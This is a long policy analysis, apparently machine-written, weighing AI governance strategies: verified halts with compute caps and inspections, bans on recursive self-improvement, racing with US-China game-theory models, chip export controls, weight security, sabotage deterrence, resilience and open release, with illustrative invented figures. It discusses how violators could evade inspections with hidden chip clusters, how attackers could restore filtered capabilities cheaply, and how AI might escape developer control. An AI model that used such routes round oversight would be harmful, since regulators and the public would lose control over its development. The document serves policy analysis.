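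| 10,000 | 1 day | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

A violator could exceed the cap with a cluster that inspectors might never find. But training a model with 100 times more computation than the cap allows would take more than 3,000 chips if done within a year. The low cap therefore gives inspectors a margin of error, as long as the research ban works. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, a violator could train an equally capable model a year later with only about 300 chips.

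If intelligence agencies suspected a site, the agreement would allow a challenge inspection within 24 hours. But its governing council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The other could still use satellites, spies and whistleblowers.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors can detect new training much more easily than they can tell whether people are using an existing model for dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought existing models probably couldn't contribute much to such research. METR's November 2026 estimate that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration makes that assumption doubtful.

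It also weakens the plan for enforcing the research ban, which relies on interviewing researchers, tracking their jobs and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to watch, but those companies could run far more AI agents. A halt that began now would therefore require monitoring inference as well as training.

### Narrower bans and slowdowns

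Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, called for a narrower limit in September. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) wants countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. He also wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a later deal between the United States and China.

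Requiring people to do most of the research would restrict developers less than MIRI's agreement, since companies could still train larger models. Compliance would be harder to check, though, because inspectors would have to know what a company's AI agents were working on, and the same agent might both write software for customers and improve training programs. Evaluators working inside a few large companies might be able to track this, but they couldn't monitor thousands of small groups running downloaded models.

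Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a much broader bill in the US Congress, but it has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

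Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill also covers systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so by their own description the bill would outlaw models already in use. MIRI's agreement would sacrifice fewer benefits because it would let people keep using those models.

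Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna planned to include a temporary ban on it in a wider bill, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). The Sanders–Casar bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, but its pause wouldn't depend on reaching them, so the pause could begin in one country alone.

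Companies could also agree to slow down together. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sanders's office, cites statements by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and by Amodei that they would support a pause or slowdown if others joined. Earlier promises are a reason for caution. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, another release from the office, points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. Anthropic has since made its promise depend on what competitors do. An agreement among companies would need outside inspectors, and would work best if inference is costly, because few companies would then have to join.

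A slowdown can take two forms with very different effects. Developers could work at half speed, or governments could limit software progress to one doubling every 90 days, roughly the pace before automation. In the earlier example based on Forethought's formula, 20 doublings took 99 days if self-improvement compounded and 5.4 years if it was bottlenecked.

| Rule | Extra time if compounding | Extra time if bottlenecked |
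|---|---|---|
| Half speed | 99 days | 5.4 years |
| Speed limit | 4.7 years | 1.7 years |

Halving the speed of frontier development causes the longest delay where slowing down is least useful. A speed limit mainly slows compounding progress, and a government could impose one under the powers proposed in the SAFE AI Act. Officials would need a reliable way to measure progress inside companies, which they don't yet have.

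### Halting alone, halting together or preparing to halt

Scher and colleagues agree with the usual objection that a halt by one country would fail because its rivals would continue. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would gain perhaps two years. They therefore want the two countries to bring all others into the deal. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while countries that stayed out would lose access to new chips and could face sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage.

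Governments can also build the means to halt development without yet using them. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with measures such as tracking chips, setting up hotlines, sharing the locations of large data centres and giving notice of major training runs. The United States and China could then test inspections on each other's chips. A 2024 study cited by Scher and colleagues estimated that developers would need two to five years to build on-chip monitoring that could withstand tampering by a state. On-site inspections could start sooner, but the 120 days for registering clusters is already longer than METR's latest doubling time for AI time horizons.

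The values below are invented and extend the earlier example. Continuing without preparation has the values that open release had in that example, and a verified joint halt has the values that the halt had.

| Policy | Value if compounding | Value if bottlenecked | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country halts | −90 | 40 | 150 |
| Verified joint halt now | 60 | −20 | 100 |
| Prepare, and halt in time if needed | 50 | 75 | 10 |
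| Prepare, but halt too late | −95 | 75 | 155 |
| Continue without preparing | −100 | 80 | 160 |

If one country halts alone, it gives up benefits but hardly reduces the danger. With these numbers, a government that maximizes expected value would need to be more than 80% sure of compounding to prefer halting alone to continuing without preparation. It would need to be only about 38% sure to prefer a verified joint halt.

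Preparing for a halt has the smallest regret if the halt comes in time and almost the largest if it doesn't. When these two outcomes are averaged, preparing has a lower maximum regret than an immediate joint halt if the chance of halting in time is above about 38%. But governments can't have a verified joint halt today, because the inspection system doesn't exist and, as Scher and colleagues admit, neither does the political will. Among the remaining options, preparing has the lowest maximum regret unless the chance of halting in time is below about 3%.

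Scher and colleagues nonetheless warn against planning to pause later, because chips will spread, governments may build secret data centres, and nobody knows which training run will produce the first dangerous model. These are good reasons to start preparing now and to set the trigger early, but they justify an immediate halt only if it would work without the missing inspectors.

### Better algorithms, more chips and concentrated power

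As algorithms improve, inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would take a little over a year. Monitoring would then have to extend to ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible, so they would restrict research. The restriction could slow ordinary progress, but a single discovery could still upset the agreement. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed for training about sevenfold.

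Chips could keep accumulating even if research stops. If the world's raw computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year through a three-year halt, developers would have about 18 times as much when the halt ended and could make several years' progress at once. MIRI's agreement would let its council limit chip production, and the council could also raise the training cap in small steps after the halt.

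A country might also break the agreement openly. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass the cap in three hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. The agreement requires countries to give a year's notice before leaving, but a government racing to build superintelligence might ignore that. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, which could give other countries a decade or more to respond, but decided the chips were too useful. They suggest that the United States and China could instead install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters.

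Enforcement would also give governments great power. They would know where the chips are, approve training runs, monitor researchers and decide what research is legal. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people, and that limits on inspectors' authority could reduce abuse. Their reply is strong if self-improvement compounds. If bottlenecks slow self-improvement and superintelligence is far away, people would live under the new controls without avoiding a comparable danger.

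### Verdicts for the eight cases

A halt can't recall published models or restore their safeguards. Based on the compute needed in the filtering experiments, attackers could restore filtered-out knowledge to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP using less than 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is half the level at which monitoring begins. Sixteen H100 GPUs could do this in under four days.

The verdicts below are inferences. "Prepared halt" means that governments build the inspection system now and stop development when a trigger requires it.

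| Inference | Safeguards | Self-improvement | Verified joint halt now | Prepared halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Lasting | Bottlenecked | Holds up if governments can lift it, with much delay for little gain | Holds up at low cost |
| Cheap | Lasting | Compounding | Could fail badly if small groups use existing models for research | Could fail badly, because many groups must stop at once |
| Cheap | Removable | Bottlenecked | Holds up against new dangers, but not misuse of published models | Could fail badly if someone publishes a dangerous model first |
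| Cheap | Removable | Compounding | Could fail badly, because published models allow both misuse and research | Probably fails badly |
| Costly | Lasting | Bottlenecked | Holds up if governments can lift it, with much delay for little gain | Holds up at low cost |
| Costly | Lasting | Compounding | Holds up if inspectors monitor inference at large sites | Holds up if it starts in time |
| Costly | Removable | Bottlenecked | Holds up if governments can lift it, with some protection against misuse | Holds up until running costs fall |
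| Costly | Removable | Compounding | Holds up while research needs large sites | Holds up only if it starts before the weights spread |

A halt by one country could fail badly in all four compounding cases. In the bottlenecked cases the country would mainly lose time.

### What would make a halt, or its absence, fail badly

A joint halt would fail badly if it stopped careful developers while others continued and built a superintelligence that nobody could control. That would require models able to do AI research, and enough chips to run them, to be out of inspectors' reach. Cheap inference and published weights make this more likely each month the halt is delayed. A halt could also fail badly if a major power broke it and other countries could not respond in time. If bottlenecks limit AI self-improvement, the danger is that governments never lift the halt and people permanently lose freedom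 and decades of medical and economic progress.

Not halting would fail badly only if self-improvement compounds, the resulting AI doesn't do what people intend, and no other measure stops it in time. Someone who gave each condition a 50% chance and treated them as independent would get a 12.5% chance of failure, slightly above the 10% that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable. At 20% each, the result would be 0.8%. The 50% and 20% figures are invented, and treating the conditions as independent probably understates the danger, because compounding would also leave other measures less time to work.

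## Does trying to keep a technological lead work in every case?

A government that doubts that its rivals would keep to a joint halt may try to stay ahead of them instead. Supporters of this strategy think someone will build the most powerful AI regardless of treaties, so a careful builder should build it first. If nobody else is close, a careful leader can stop for several months to test a new system and make it safe. It can also decide who gets access and on what conditions.

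In the United States the argument is mostly about China. Some people want a coalition of democracies to reach superintelligence first, so that it can defend itself against any authoritarian state that gets there later. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opposes negotiated limits on a technology that could greatly increase a state's power. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

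A leader with a six-month lead can use those months for safety work or for getting further ahead, but not for both, and each month it waits brings its rival a month closer. Anthropic's promise to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind follows the same logic. Such evidence may be rare, since open-weight models are only four to seven months behind in cyber ability.

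### What a six-month lead is worth

In this invented example, two companies start with equally good software, and one automates its research six months before the other. After automating, each company takes 90 days to complete its first doubling of software. Later doublings follow Forethought's formula, with r at 1.2 if self-improvement compounds and 0.8 if it is bottlenecked. The table shows the leader's software as a multiple of the follower's.

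| Time since the leader automated its research | Compounding | Bottlenecked |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 12 months | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 18 months | 21 | 2.2 |
| 24 months | About 620 | 1.9 |

The follower is always six months behind, but the advantage those six months give the leader changes greatly. The two columns are nearly the same for the first half-year. The example leaves out spying, copying and any limit on how good software can get, all of which would shrink the largest numbers. Even a huge software advantage would take time to turn into factories or weapons.

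The leader could pause for five months of its six-month lead to work on safety. If self-improvement compounds, its software after two years would then be only twice as good as the follower's, instead of 620 times as good. If self-improvement is bottlenecked, it would be 1.1 times as good instead of 1.9 times, a small loss. The strategy therefore depends most on the leader's self-restraint when the leader has the most to gain by not pausing.

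### How the prize drives the race

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most human mental work. In the first game, each country chooses once. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage.

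Root then adds powerful new weapons that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds of play, and the option of striking first. Each addition makes competition fiercer and less stable. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when Root includes risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation or AI that does not do what people intend.

An earlier RAND model helps to explain why shared danger doesn't always stop a race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two identical countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them builds AGI. The first country gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of coming first, but a country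 that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x. If the rival holds back, a country that accelerates gains:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If a country gains by accelerating while the other holds back, both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If it loses by doing so, mutual restraint is stable, but so is a race, and the countries have to trust each other enough to choose restraint.

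The third unknown fact, whether self-improvement compounds or is bottlenecked, affects how large c must be for restraint to be stable. To illustrate with invented numbers, let x be 0.25. If self-improvement compounds, coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, so restraint is stable only if c is above 20. If it is bottlenecked, coming first is worth 60 and coming second 50, so c only has to be above 2.5. Compounding probably also raises c, since people have less time to correct mistakes, but unless c rises above 20, countries race in the case where racing is most dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would leave less time for alignment work and divert resources from it.

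Once a country expects its rival to accelerate, the danger no longer affects its choice. With the compounding numbers, joining the race is worth 60 − c and holding back is worth 40 − c, so joining is better by 20 however large c is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using real options analysis. A catastrophe that hits both sides whoever causes it doesn't favour waiting, even though waiting should be valuable when a mistake would be terrible, and the fear of coming second then determines the choice.

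This result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose c is 15 if one country accelerates and 40 if both do. If its rival accelerates, a country then gets 20 from joining the race and 25 from holding back, so it should hold back. Abraham and colleagues list this kind of change as an extension to their model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to go and a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

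Repeated choices can also help countries sustain restraint. In the version of the RAND model where AGI may arrive in any round, Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is probably far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. Root found that repetition made matters worse, but the two results are compatible because repeated games of this kind usually have both cooperative and hostile equilibria. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration, so Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification.

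The model gives both countries an even chance of coming first, but a country far ahead has less to gain by rushing, which gives some support to keeping a lead. If accelerating raised its chance only from 90% to 95%, the same formula gives a gain of 0.05 × 80 = 4 before counting the danger, and a modest c would be enough to make holding back the better choice. A large, secure lead may therefore reduce the leader's incentive to rush, but the race could still be unsafe because the trailing country might still want to rush.

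*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both states. Whether that is right depends on how dangerous both governments believe a race to be, and nobody can learn those beliefs from a game-theory model.

### Limiting a rival's chips

The US government can also try to slow China down without speeding up American development. It has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent these chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in November to stop them from getting around the restrictions through remote access (BIS, 2026).

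According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, the rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States.

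"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed, or about 760 H100s, at one data centre or a linked group of them. At the speeds used earlier for hidden clusters, 760 H100s would take about four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But they could run about 20 copies of a model that needs three dozen chips, and each copy could serve many users. Chinese companies could apparently also rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, which would be enough for inference but not for a large training run.

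The rule therefore limits training more than use if inference takes little compute. If inference takes a lot, 760 chips can't support much use, and China needs large numbers of chips to use the most capable AI as well as to train it. Chip controls then slow its companies, armed forces and automated research.

Chip controls also affect the pace of research. In Tadepalli's model, a company with a quarter of the research chips and the same labour progresses at about 54% of the speed. The effect should be strongest where scarce chips are the bottleneck, which is also where a lead is worth least. If software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, controls may delay the start of a rival's acceleration without preventing it. In the compounding example, a delay of a few months could still matter a lot.

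Critics of the controls argue that they push rivals to use chips more efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American rules, and adapted its software to their slower connections. The leader can copy such methods once a rival publishes them and run them on more chips, so greater efficiency doesn't cancel an advantage in hardware. But it lets anyone reach a given level of danger with fewer chips, which makes thresholds based on compute less effective. The controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which would remain even if the United States later lifted the controls.

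The remote-access rule is too new to show how much it will slow Chinese developers.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

Stealing a model's weights can erase in a day a lead that chip controls took years to build. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive, and a thief who copies it gets the result of the training run without needing the chips used to train it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes protecting weights in its plan for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals and for managing rivalry between states.

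The value of this protection depends mainly on the cost of running the model. If inference is cheap, a thief can run many copies at once or sell access to others. If it is costly, only a state or a large company can use the stolen model fully, although a smaller thief may need only a few good answers. Chip controls and weight security support each other because a rival needs both a good model and the chips to run it.

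How much damage a theft does depends on the other two facts. If safeguards can be removed, the thief can use the model without them. If self-improvement compounds, the thief can also use the model to build stronger ones, and a thief who was six months behind has caught up. If safeguards last and self-improvement is bottlenecked, a theft mostly costs the company money.

Strict access controls slow down a company's researchers and make it harder for outside evaluators to test models. But a company can tighten security without predicting the three facts, and it can relax the controls later, whereas it can't recover stolen weights.

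Export law has moved in the other direction. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of certain model weights, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule abolishes the classification for weights. The United States has tightened control of chips while removing one of the controls on the models companies train on them. An export classification does little to stop hackers, but it could have limited where companies keep their weights.

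Security also can't preserve a lead when other developers publish their models. When Chinese developers release their best weights, the leader's advantage over anyone who can afford to run those models shrinks to the lag between open and closed models. If users can remove the safeguards, the models' dangerous abilities spread too.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A country that falls behind may threaten to sabotage the leader's project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence to provoke sabotage, because a rival would fear for its survival. The threats escalate from spying and covert interference with training to open cyberattacks, and then to strikes on data centres. To keep this stable, states would tell each other what the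 steps of escalation are and build large data centres away from cities.

MAIM is hard to combine with a strategy of staying ahead. It protects the follower by limiting how far the leader can go, and the leader faces the same threat it makes to others. A government can't plan to use a six-month lead to dominate its rivals and also rely on mutual deterrence to keep the peace.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the deterrence argument into three steps. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, it must be willing to sabotage the project, and the United States must then back down instead of risking a world war. If each step had a 70% chance given the earlier ones (an illustrative figure), the chance of all three would be about 34%.

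Deterrence works best when AI progress is quick enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to respond. IAPS point out that a very fast takeoff could catch the rival unprepared, while a slow one might never give the leader a decisive advantage, so the rival would have no reason to attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that deterrence also requires a stage of development that others can detect and at which an attack would still prevent superintelligence.

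Detection may be the weakest part of the MAIM proposal. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats this difficulty as one of the clearest differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Even with inside access to Anthropic, METR could not rule out a speed-up as low as 1.3-fold or as high as 3-fold, and spies would have worse access. They might also have no more than 75 days, which is how long software took to double ten times in the earlier compounding example, where the first doubling took 12 days.

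The problem is smaller where progress depends on hardware. Satellites can find large data centres, which are also easy targets. If inference takes a lot of compute, automated research needs many chips, and a rival can at least see where they are. A rival would have much more trouble detecting a new algorithm that makes the same data centre ten times as productive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a model of competing firms to show that the longer new capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build by breaking an agreement to go slowly. Declared data centres and outside evaluators would therefore help both deterrence and a treaty.

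Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that threats of preventive war are credible and prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues, however, that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to turn those threats into an orderly system of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that the danger exists whether or not anyone endorses it. If so, clear communication and remote data centres would be worth having in every case, but that is no reason to rely on threats of sabotage. If bottlenecks limit AI self-improvement, a false alarm could start a war over an advantage that would have faded by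 itself.

### Which parts hold up

The verdicts below are inferences. "Racing" means developing as fast as possible to stay ahead and trusting the leader to use its lead well. The last column covers controlling chips and securing model weights without racing.

| Inference | Safeguards | Self-improvement | Racing | What chip controls and weight security add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Lasting | Bottlenecked | Holds up, though the lead is worth little | Little, at some cost to trade |
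| Cheap | Lasting | Compounding | Could fail badly, because rivals stay close and safety work suffers | Some time, mainly by preventing theft |
| Cheap | Removable | Bottlenecked | Could fail badly if someone publishes a dangerous model | Protection for closed models only |
| Cheap | Removable | Compounding | Probably fails badly | Some time, until a rival publishes a similar model |
| Costly | Lasting | Bottlenecked | Holds up, though the lead is worth little | A slower rival, with little at stake |
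| Costly | Lasting | Compounding | Could fail badly unless the leader stops for safety | Much time, because rivals need chips for research |
| Costly | Removable | Bottlenecked | Holds up until running costs fall | Fewer groups able to misuse a model |
| Costly | Removable | Compounding | Could fail badly | Much time, if the weights stay secure |

Weight security is the only policy considered here that is worth having in every case. Chip controls rarely do great harm, but much of their benefit depends on inference requiring a lot of compute. Racing helps mainly if AI self-improvement compounds, and then only if the leader gives up most of its lead to make the system safe.

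Governments could test a leader's good intentions before the lead becomes valuable. A company or country that says it will use its lead to work on safety can state in advance how many months it will wait, which results would let it continue, and who can check that it complies. If rivals could verify such a promise, they would also have less reason to race or attack.

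## Do open release and social resilience work in every case?

Halts, chip controls and tight security are all meant to limit who can build or use the most capable AI. Some people expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do. They favor resilience, which means strengthening systems that attackers could target with AI, such as software, public health and elections, and improving society's ability to recover from harm. Many of them also support open release, in which developers publish the weights of capable models.

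People often recommend open release and social resilience together, but they carry different risks. A government that pays for better hospital software loses some money if the expected danger never comes. But if it allows the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous, it can't get the weights back.

### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades because companies and institutions change slowly. They doubt that anyone can give well-founded probabilities for AI disasters, so they want governments to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

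Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience into four groups of measures:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency rules and technical experts in government
- preparing directly, with early-warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
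- spreading AI and power over it, through open releases, competition and several regulators instead of one

They describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies. They admit that the fourth would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. A government can later reverse its policies on competition or regulators, but it can't recall model weights that are already public.

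People with very different expectations accept much of this programme. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025) with three of the *AI 2027* forecasters. They agree that developers should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models, and that governments need more expertise. They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it. They do not include publishing the weights of the most capable models among their points of agreement.

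Researchers disagree about whether resilience is enough. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so society would have many chances to intervene even if AI learned to improve itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people could control it without aligning it. For example, an AI that escaped its developer's control could do harm even if no bank or hospital had adopted it.

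Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic make that claim hard to maintain, but they don't refute the main argument that obstacles outside the laboratory would still limit what AI can do. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement makes AI's effects very different from those of the past. The case for relying on resilience alone therefore depends on bottlenecks limiting the effects of self-improvement.

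### Can resilience make up for coming second?

Resilience may also help a country compete, as Jackson (2026) argues in RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. The sociologist Charles Perrow observed that in complex, tightly connected systems some accidents are inevitable, whatever safety devices people install. If AI agents regularly cause such accidents, a country's gains from AI will depend partly on how well it contains the damage.

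Jackson illustrates this with a simple model of two competitors. The winner gets advanced AI first, and the runner-up gets it later with similar benefits but 5% less harm from accidents and disruption. Each competitor's level of harm never changes. If the benefits of AI slightly outweigh the harm, the runner-up's total gain eventually overtakes the winner's. If the benefits are slightly smaller than the harm, the winner keeps taking a net loss while the runner-up makes a small net gain.

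The result depends heavily on benefits and costs being nearly equal. Let B be the yearly benefits, C the winner's yearly costs and D the runner-up's delay. Measured from the winner's start, the runner-up pulls ahead after:

D × (B − 0.95C) ÷ 0.05C

As an invented example, suppose the benefits are 100 a year and the delay is two years. The runner-up pulls ahead after about four years if the costs are 95, but after 42 years if they are 50. This also requires both sides' benefits to stay equal. With costs of 95, a winner whose benefits stayed 5% higher would never be overtaken. Jackson's model therefore fits much better in a world where bottlenecks let the runner-up catch up than in one where the leader's advantage compounds.

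Frelinger and Mueller apply similar thinking to military rivalry. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, the United States would develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons and make its own AI industry harder to disrupt, so that a sudden advance would be less likely to lead to aggression. It would not race for advanced AI or try to slow its development.

Whether a country can withstand a rival's lead depends on how long the lead lasts. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones. A country facing a temporary lead has to get through a few dangerous years. If the lead reinforces itself, the country has to hold off a rival that keeps getting stronger, and resilience only gives it more time.

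### What resilience would take against an engineered virus

RAND tested American preparedness in ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

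Participants in the exercises disagreed about whether AI strengthens existing biological threats or transforms them, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on dangerous groups. Their policy recommendations depended on these judgements. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning highest among the capabilities, and these would be useful whichever side is right. The exercises show what experienced people would want in a crisis, but not whether those measures would work.

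CEPI's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) calls for closer civilian and military cooperation on rapid medical countermeasures, including against engineered pathogens. The mission's goal is to have a vaccine ready about 100 days after scientists identify a new pandemic threat. A rough calculation shows why early warning matters so much. Suppose infections double every week and nothing slows the spread. If health officials spot the virus at 100 infections, there will be about 2 million by the time the vaccine is ready. If they spot it three weeks later, there will be about 16 million. Factories and clinics would still have to make the vaccine and give it to people.

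Narayanan and Kapoor point out that existing defences against bioterrorism, such as limits on dangerous materials and equipment, also work against terrorists who use AI. That is a good reason to strengthen them. But if AI greatly increases the number of people able to make a virus, more attempts will succeed even if the defences still stop most of them.

These preparations have to be made before a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier set of RAND exercises in which participants stressed that a successful response would depend on work done in advance. They wanted stronger infrastructure, the ability to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly, and a detailed response plan.

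### Finding software flaws faster than people can fix them

Software is easier to defend than human bodies because developers can repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated searches for flaws to favour defenders. Evidence from the Firefox browser supports this view. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Claude Mythos had found in a single version, roughly four times what it would normally expect in a year.

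Mozilla controls its own code and can send updates directly to users, which many organisations can't do. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that new models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. It also criticises the US government for restricting models instead of helping critical infrastructure defend itself. Smaller companies are exposed too. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cites Verizon figures showing that at least one in five cyber incidents the previous year targeted a company with fewer than 1,000 employees.

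Finding flaws faster could leave organisations that are slow to install fixes worse off, while protecting everyone else. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the same program and 95% install a fix within a month. The other 500 remain exposed. Attackers can study the fix to work out what the flaw was, as in the GLM 5.3 attacks on Firefox, and use AI agents to look for all 500.

Jackson recommends limiting what AI agents can access and how fast they can act, and keeping manual fallbacks in case AI systems fail. Data-centre operators should be able to switch off one customer's misbehaving AI without shutting down the whole site. But a company may hesitate to pay for protection when its suppliers' weaknesses can still harm it, which is an argument for public funding. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* recommends that governments fund searches for flaws in open-source software. It also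 recommends extending Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to Mythos, to the systems that run critical infrastructure.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release worry most about concentrated power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. The Journal of Democracy essay *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open models as a tool for activists who oppose authoritarian governments. An activist who runs a model privately doesn't have to trust a company that could cut off access or hand over records.

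Open release also helps with safety in some ways. If thousands of businesses rely on one closed model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when only a few companies can build leading models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety work requires. Defenders use open models too. Axios reports that the security company Aisle combines closed models with specially trained open ones to find bugs at a fraction of the usual cost.

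The companies in this debate have money at stake. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models, as Masnick (2026) recounts on Techdirt. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days later, while Anthropic did not. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The main argument against publishing a leading model is still that nobody can undo it, whereas a developer that waits can publish later. Supporters of open release can fairly reply that power may also be hard to take back once a few companies have it.

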